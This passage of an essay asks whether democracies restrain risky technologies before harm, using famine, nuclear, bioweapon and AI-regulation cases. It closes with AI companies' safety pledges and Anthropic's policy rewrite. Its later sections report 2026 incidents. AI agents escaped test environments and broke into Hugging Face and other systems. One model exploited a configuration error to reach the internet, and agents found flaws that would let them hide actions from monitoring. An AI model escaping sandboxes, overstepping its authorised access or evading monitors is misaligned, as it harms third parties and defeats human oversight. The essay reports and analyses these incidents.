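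One of these arguments comes from selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each $1 million. A president who depends on 50 million voters could give each only $20, so she would do better to spend the money on a public good worth $30 to each voter. Elected leaders therefore have a stronger incentive to provide things that benefit everyone, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why AI would change this. The argument applies to disaster prevention only if voters notice the benefit, and the county election results that Healy and Malhotra studied suggest that they often don't.

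They also argue that democracy's ability to correct errors will become more valuable, because policy will be more uncertain and rulers who live much longer could entrench their mistakes. As with Runciman's crises, that ability is of little help in a catastrophe that allows only one chance.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that governments will stop caring about citizens once AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue. Oil states are the usual precedent. Goldstein and Salib reply that rulers of such states can ignore the public because the state owns the oil and sells it abroad, whereas if private citizens own the AI, the state still has to persuade them to hand over the revenue. Norway remains responsive to its voters despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Citizens who withhold taxes also have less bargaining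 power if the government has AI that can do the work of police and soldiers.

Their main weakness is that they say little about whether liberal societies will survive the transition. To show why a safe but imperfect plan can be better than a gamble on an ideal one, they imagine an illiberal plan with a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible future, and a liberal plan that is certain to achieve 45% of it. The liberal plan has the higher expected value, 45% against 10%. But if it also had only a 20% chance of success, its expected value would be 9%, slightly below the illiberal plan's. They similarly play down externalities because most are local, like car crashes, although the dispute is about the few that are not.

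They do accept that democracies will need new rules, perhaps radical ones. For example, if every AI could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy the election. They therefore suggest capping AIs' total share of the vote or denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person.

### Famines and natural disasters

The best-known evidence for democracy is about famine. In "Democracy as a Universal Value" (1999), the economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His evidence is historical rather than statistical, but India and China are a useful comparison because both were very poor. India had a terrible famine in 1943 under British rule and has had none on that scale since independence. In China, a famine killed about 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials had exaggerated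 their harvests, and according to Sen the government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. China had no free press to correct the figure or opposition party to campaign on the deaths.

The rule may have exceptions. Olivier Rubin (2009) points to deadly food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen himself calculated with Jean Drèze, in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), that India's death rate in ordinary times was enough above China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had. Indian democracy was good at preventing starvation that made headlines, but much worse at reducing everyday deaths from malnutrition and disease.

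In "The Death Toll from Natural Disasters" (2005), Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. By his estimate, a country of 100 million people would go from about 940 disaster deaths a year to about 180 if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies also had fewer deaths after he allowed for income and geography.

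Wealth confounds the comparison, because democracies tend to be rich. Controlling for income helps, but it can also hide part of democracy's effect. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run, and some of that money pays for safer buildings. If autocracies hide deaths, official figures also understate how much safer democracies are. When the Banqiao dam in China collapsed in 1975, tens of thousands of people died, and the government treated the death toll as a state secret until 2005.

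Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2011) found that, among autocracies, earthquakes killed more people where the ruling party was weakly organised. A leader who depends on a durable party may have more reason to enforce building codes, even without elections.

### Pandemics and climate policy

In the first year of Covid-19, autocracies seemed to do better than democracies. In "Curse of Democracy", Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo (2021) found that more democratic countries had more deaths and larger economic losses in 2020. To separate the effect of democracy from the effects of other traits common in democracies, they used historical circumstances that had influenced which countries became democratic. They attributed both outcomes to weaker and narrower restrictions at the start of the outbreak.

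Their study relied on reported deaths, which depend on how much a government tests and how much it admits. Excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level, is harder to hide. Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney (2022) used this measure and found that more democratic countries had *lower* excess mortality. But excess deaths have to be estimated where records are poor, and countries also differ in age, health and geography, so neither study is conclusive.

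How well China's handling of Covid-19 compares with other countries' depends on the date of the comparison. Strict controls kept deaths very low for almost three years. The government then dropped them abruptly in December 2022, when many old people still lacked booster doses. It reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over. China had saved many lives by acting quickly, but it kept its strict controls long after vaccines and milder variants had changed the risks.

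Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) compared how 185 countries responded to climate change between 1990 and 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments, such as ratifying treaties, but democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. A pledge without lower emissions does not pass the test of restraint in advance. Wealth confounds this comparison too, because rich countries burn more fuel and can also better afford to replace it. Porter and Gibbons cite Stefan Wurster (2013), who found that any democratic advantage is limited to environmental problems that are local or technically easy. Climate change is neither local nor technically easy.

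### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. A strong containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives.

The American system had missed a warning. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to give operators new instructions, but it did not. The response to the accident was quick and public. Within seven months, a presidential commission published a report that criticised both the regulator and the company. The regulator tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the utilities created an institute to inspect one another's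 plants.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had no full containment building. A similar reactor near Leningrad had suffered a partial meltdown in 1975, and tests in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power. Soviet officials kept the 1975 accident secret and did not make the danger from the control rods clear to operators. They evacuated the nearest town about 36 hours after the explosion and told the public only on 28 April, after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the World Health Organization later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation.

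The Soviet government corrected the design afterwards, so governments that are not democracies can also correct mistakes after harm. But secrecy had kept the lesson of 1975 from the people who needed it. The comparison is imperfect, because the reactors were different and the Soviet Union was poorer. Elected governments have also hidden nuclear accidents. Harold Macmillan's government in Britain withheld the full report on the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which stayed secret for thirty years. Democracy also did not prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011, which a commission of the Japanese parliament blamed on collusion between the operator, the regulators and the government. But the commission published that finding while the operator was still in business.

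### Biological weapons

The United States developed biological weapons from the Second World War until November 1969, when President Nixon renounced them. He ended the offensive programme, ordered the stockpile destroyed and, the next year, extended the ban to toxins. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibited such weapons internationally.

The United States showed restraint in advance by giving up biological weapons it had never used in war. Elections were only part of the reason. Nixon acted on an internal review, and his advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from germs that poorer enemies could copy. But he also faced public pressure. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and members of Congress had begun asking about both chemical and biological weapons.

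The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

This is a better comparison than the reactors because the American and Soviet governments faced the same technology and both had nuclear weapons. It does not show that democracies always renounce biological weapons, since the United States and Britain had built them. The CIA also kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975, in a hearing that no Soviet legislature could have held. The convention had no inspections, so the United States could not ensure Soviet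 restraint by giving up its own weapons.

### China's rules on AI

China offers the strongest current evidence that an autocracy can regulate new technology quickly. It introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and on synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023. Its rules on generative AI took effect that August, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They require companies to have some public services assessed and registered, and to keep AI output in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

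China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children, and have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. As the rules approached, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents, so companies evidently took the rules seriously. But an elected legislature was faster on this subject, since California's law on companion chatbots had taken effect in January 2026.

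Business also has structural power over Chinese officials. In December 2023 a regulator published draft limits on spending in video games, and Tencent and NetEase lost about $80 billion of market value in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website within weeks. When a government can impose and withdraw rules without a long debate, the rules it makes to correct a problem may not last.

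More importantly, China's rules deal mainly with political content, fraud, privacy, addiction and harm to children. Some of these are serious dangers to users, while others mainly threaten the Communist Party. The generative AI rules exempt research and systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, even though a very capable model could be stolen or escape control before its release. None of the rules described here limits how powerful a model a company may train, or requires it to prove beforehand that the model could not help someone build a biological weapon. A government framework from 2024, updated in 2025, discusses such misuse and the loss of human control over AI, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

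## How far the lessons of earlier technologies apply to AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from banks, chemicals, medicines and aircraft. It applies to AI only if AI resembles them in the ways that made governments slow or quick to act.

*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026) compares finance with digital technology. This working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses eighteen case studies of the 2008 financial crisis and the digital finance that followed to identify six difficulties for regulators. Firms know more than their supervisors. Risks to a whole system are hard to recognise. Rules go out of date, regulators who intervene late have to undo what has developed in the meantime, enforcement may not achieve its purpose, and countries struggle to coordinate.

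In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Philipp Paech, a financial lawyer at the London School of Economics, draws parallels between finance and the technology industry. Before 2008, a "shadow banking" sector of about $60 trillion did the work of banks almost entirely out of regulators' sight. Technology companies likewise give only partial or late accounts of how their algorithms work, or none at all. A handful of firms also supply the chips, cloud computing and AI models that everyone else depends on, so trouble at one of them could spread, much as losses spread between banks.

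Paech and Cohen think digital regulators have the harder job. The technology changes faster, the algorithms are opaque, companies operate across several sectors at once, and early choices become entrenched sooner. Paech adds that financial supervisors could at least agree after 2008 that they wanted stability, whereas governments regulating digital technology disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation.

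That difference matters a great deal for social media. It probably matters less for engineered pathogens or attacks on power grids, which hardly any government wants to suffer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol despite disagreeing about many other issues.

The parallels show that digital regulators face familiar difficulties, but not how often governments overcome them, because case studies of a crisis start from a failure. Paech and Cohen mainly recommend that governments commit resources on the scale of the reforms after 2008. But governments committed those resources because their banks had just collapsed, which fits the pattern that Dagher found in finance. Paech praises the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, which followed procedures prepared in advance. However, the government calmed that panic by protecting every depositor, and it has no comparable way to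 reimburse the victims of an epidemic.

### How much can change while legislators wait

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months. A month earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80% success rate.

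The EU has postponed some of its requirements for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. If the length of tasks that the best AI models can handle doubles every four months, it will grow sixteenfold during that delay. For example, if the best model could handle ten-hour tasks at the original deadline, the best model at the new deadline would handle 160-hour tasks, or about four working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR itself estimated 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019–2025.

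| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | A ten-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.5 | About 440 hours (11 working weeks) |
| 4 months | 4 | 160 hours (4 working weeks) |
| 7 months | 2.3 | About 50 hours (just over a working week) |

The trend may not continue at any of these rates. It could slow if developers run short of money, computing power or suitable training data, or accelerate if AI speeds up its own development. METR also considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so researchers may not notice a change straight away. Extending the trend over several years gives implausible results. American regulators took more than five years to finish about two-thirds of the rules that the Dodd-Frank Act required. If task length doubled every four months, five years would take it from ten hours to more than 160 years of full-time work.

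Task length is also a poor measure of risk. A hospital can't use a system that fails half the time, but a criminal who can try a hundred times might. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions. The duties the EU postponed cover uses such as hiring and lending, where the damage depends mainly on how many employers and banks use a faulty system. The calculation shows how far the best models might advance during an ordinary legislative delay, but it doesn't measure how much the delay increases the danger to Europeans.

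When technology changes quickly, a law that lists dangerous techniques may be out of date before it takes effect. The 1938 law that let Frances Kelsey hold back thalidomide stayed useful because it applied to any new drug, including those invented after Congress passed it. Paech similarly wants rules to apply to what a product does, whatever its legal form or technology, and wants regulators to have authority to act on forecasts of risk.

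### When there may be no second attempt

Governments can correct a technology after it causes harm only if society survives the harm, can trace it to its cause and can still remove the cause. All three conditions held for the 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two crashes.

Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model from use the way regulators ground an aircraft, because its developer has published the files needed to run it. Once people have copied those files, the developer can't recall them, even if a researcher discovers a year later that the model can help design a pathogen. When companies stopped making CFCs, the ozone layer could recover as the gases already released broke down, but copies of a model remain usable after its developer stops distributing it.

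Harm may also be difficult to trace. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it during a test. But outsiders depended on OpenAI's records to learn what had happened. LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies might not report similar incidents, because the EU's reporting duty has important limits. It also cites two other incidents from 2026, at the software site RubyGems and at an Australian government health portal.

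Optimists and pessimists differ most on whether people would survive the accidents they need to learn from. Suppose regulators have to learn from ten serious accidents before a technology is safe, and each accident has a 5% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of an unrecoverable accident. If the chance per accident were 0.1% instead, the total risk would be only about 1%, and learning from accidents would look much more reasonable. Nobody can measure the chance per accident for AI or infer it from the history of earlier technologies.

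Surviving accidents can also make people careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies a concept from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA had repeatedly launched shuttles despite damage to the seals on their booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The paper argues that this gradual drift is shortened or missing in an emerging technology. A plausible reason is that a new industry has few settled safety standards to drift from, so risky practices can be normal from the start.

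### Whether governments would still need their citizens

Banks and chemical companies influenced governments, but they never threatened to make citizens unnecessary to the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI might. They think governments serve citizens partly because the state needs them to work, pay taxes and staff the army and police. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. This dependence may give citizens even more control over governments than elections do, though it is less visible.

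Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people lose influence without any AI system rebelling. Companies replace workers with AI because those that refuse lose business. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, and they automate administration and policing to save money or keep up with rival states. People can still vote, but governments have less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

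AI might weaken the power of strikes. According to the forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, workers get much of their power from the losses they can impose together. A general strike that stopped all production for a month would cost a country about 8% of its annual output. If AI did 90% of the work and kept running, the same strike would cost less than 1%.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would leave citizens dependent on the state for money when the state no longer depended on them. This would give the government leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might interrupt that progress by starting a countermovement of the kind Polanyi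 described. Unlike the future victims of a pathogen, they could organise and vote for protection while they still had leverage.

Pensioners also do not fit the theory well. They do little paid work and no military service, but elected governments still treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. Elections can therefore protect people whom the state does not need, as long as officials obey the results. A president who wanted to ignore an election today would need thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and many might refuse. Automated police and soldiers would remove that obstacle, so they threaten democracy more directly than automated office work does. Legislators can still restrict such machines, and have the most power to do so before they exist.

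Some damage could come much sooner, without AI replacing anyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, point out that agencies have limited capacity to read what the public sends them. AI can write a million coherent comments on a proposed rule, each acceptable on its own, and officials could no longer tell how many people cared about the subject or how much. This would weaken one of the ways governments learn about problems between elections.

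### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

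"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the development of products, the decision to use them, and the changes organisations must make to benefit. Each step has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

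Concern about safety slows adoption further where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for detecting sepsis that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

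This argument is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. They also think people can control AI with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs, without first giving it human values.

They are similarly relaxed about races between companies, which regulators have ended in industries such as meatpacking, mining and clothing. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. These examples are better evidence that governments can correct companies after harm than that they can restrain them in advance. New York tightened its factory laws after the Triangle fire of 1911 killed 146 garment workers. Self-driving cars crash in public and usually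 harm only a few people at a time, and officials could revoke Cruise's licence.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that criminals don't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. Their answer to misuse is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and fixed them faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Attackers could use the same testing tools, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic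 DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI out of circulation. Nuclear controls rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Stopping their spread could require control over what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want a stronger justification for any rule that restricts a product before it has done harm. Their worry about AI is reasonable, but the FDA restricts medicines and medical devices before they have done harm, and *AI as Normal Technology* cites its supervision of devices as one of the limits that keep AI safe.

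### What has happened since 2025

The economic evidence so far mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2026 they could cite Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why such figures are inconclusive. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests that barriers to adoption are low, and the missing economic gains could mean either that adoption is slow or that companies are still at an early stage of reorganising.

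Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity willingly, so their exact prediction survives. But they had based the prediction on the idea that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, which now looks doubtful.

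In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that better models still face the same barriers outside the laboratory.

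The attack on Hugging Face is a bigger problem for them, because the guide asserts that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test, before the company had sold them to anyone. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against this kind of accident. The incident does support their advice about monitoring and restricted permissions, since better monitoring and tighter restrictions might have stopped it.

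Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience also depends on governments doing preventive work, such as helping hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their computers. They admit that the American record on this has been "underwhelming", and they blame a federal government in which too many people can block action. Healy and Malhotra's findings about elections suggest another reason, which is that voters don't notice a prevented cyberattack on a hospital any more than they notice a levee that holds.

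## What AI companies have done without being compelled

Companies could do some of this preventive work themselves, and since 2023 the leading AI developers have repeatedly promised to. Most of these promises are not legally binding. Whether developers keep them is a fair test of self-regulation, because the companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and some say that AI could cause a catastrophe.

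### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed on that September, and Apple did in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased models from theft, to reward people who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and can't do. The White House did not arrange for anyone to check whether the companies kept these promises.

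In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their colleagues.

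The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that let anyone who copies them run the model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models.

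A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their defences against theft secret. High scores can also mislead, as with the 92% average for labelling AI-made images and audio, which was high partly because half of the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The scores also don't measure what companies would have done without the commitments. They do show that, almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what the industry had promised.

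At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. They were supposed to publish these thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. When the deadline came, the watchdog group The Midas Project found that most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to its announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

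Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published a policy. The late 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. Each company chooses its own threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold it never published.

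### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more specific promise earlier, in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. No other company had a policy of this kind at the time. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place.

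The policy set if-then rules. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to block that use and protect the model from criminals who might steal it. If it could not do this immediately, it could use equally strong temporary measures. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones, but it would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

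The policy affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company introduced the stricter safeguards for some of its models, including software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it has added safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. No law required these precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

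But Anthropic wrote the rules and also judged whether it had followed them. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. The lapse was trivial and the explanation is reasonable, but a bank that missed its regulator's deadline could not change the rule itself.

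On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved the stronger ones that more dangerous models would need, such as security that could stop a hostile state, into its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped the general promise to stop if it could not keep risks acceptable.

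Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. An outside expert has to review a risk report only if it covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead over every competitor. It also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The second promise will rarely apply with many competitors. If five competitors each have an independent 90% chance of having such measures, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence of each competitor's measures.

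### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This is the race between firms described earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

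The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are ready. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results don't persuade them.

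On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that it was getting harder to be confident about this. Under its policy at the time, if a model crossed that threshold, the company had to explain how it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and raised the threshold to a model that could double the speed of AI progress. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on whether its newest models might sabotage its work.

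Williams and Freund reviewed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI. They disliked it at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a famous pledge would have brought it much more scrutiny than publishing a worrying risk report will. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises and publish nothing in return. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be so damaging to the company. They therefore prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

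Other critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argues that the change is massive because Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had objected that the policy did not strictly require a pause. Both complaints can be fair, because a promise with an exception in a footnote may bind a company very little and still mislead people who rely on it.

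The history of CFCs supports part of Anthropic's case, since DuPont agreed to stop making them only after a treaty restricted its competitors too. But if companies rarely stop alone, a company that believes its product could be catastrophic should be campaigning hard for laws that stop everyone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has not campaigned as hard as its own argument implies it should.

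Anthropic withdrew the pledge after 29 months, before its models reached the levels at which it expected the pledge to become hard to keep. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February, not all of which weakened the policy. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Another revision clarified that Anthropic, like any company, is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

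### The pauses of 2026

Five months after the rewrite, companies began to pause some of their work, this time because of security incidents. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Axios put the pause at two weeks, and OpenAI later wrote in "Path to Astra" that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (31 August) that it had halted its outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

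In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Late that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

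| What the company did | Before or after harm? | How long did it last? | Who could verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August | After its agents broke into another company's systems | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The public had OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic suspended evaluations and riskier training | After its models entered outside systems | Several weeks for the training | The public had Anthropic's own account |
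| OpenAI paused its most capable models in September | After a model reached the internet | 11 days | Outside reviewers had not verified the repairs |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Before public release | No end date announced at the time | The public had press reports about internal tests |

The companies reacted within weeks, whereas governments took years to correct problems with most of the technologies described earlier. The September pause also helped uncover security flaws. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they used previously unknown flaws to escape and reach the internet. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI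 told Brotli's developers, who released a corrected version.

Eleven days is still a short time. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, and the pause delayed progress by exactly 11 days, the best models would handle tasks about 6% shorter than they otherwise would. Engineers can make repairs during a pause like this, but it is too short for legislators to act.

The pause was also hard for outsiders to follow. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce it until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could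 have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

No law required the pauses, but the companies had strong reasons of their own to act. Break-ins at other businesses alarm customers and invite lawsuits, and officials had begun to investigate. Because these failures were public and had identifiable victims, the pauses give little reason to expect the same caution about a rare catastrophe that has not yet happened.

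OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because the company gave up a release before the model had harmed the public. The decision resembles Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, except that the seller made it and could reverse it. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve it too. Keeping the model inside the company does not remove the danger, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

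### Asking everyone to slow down

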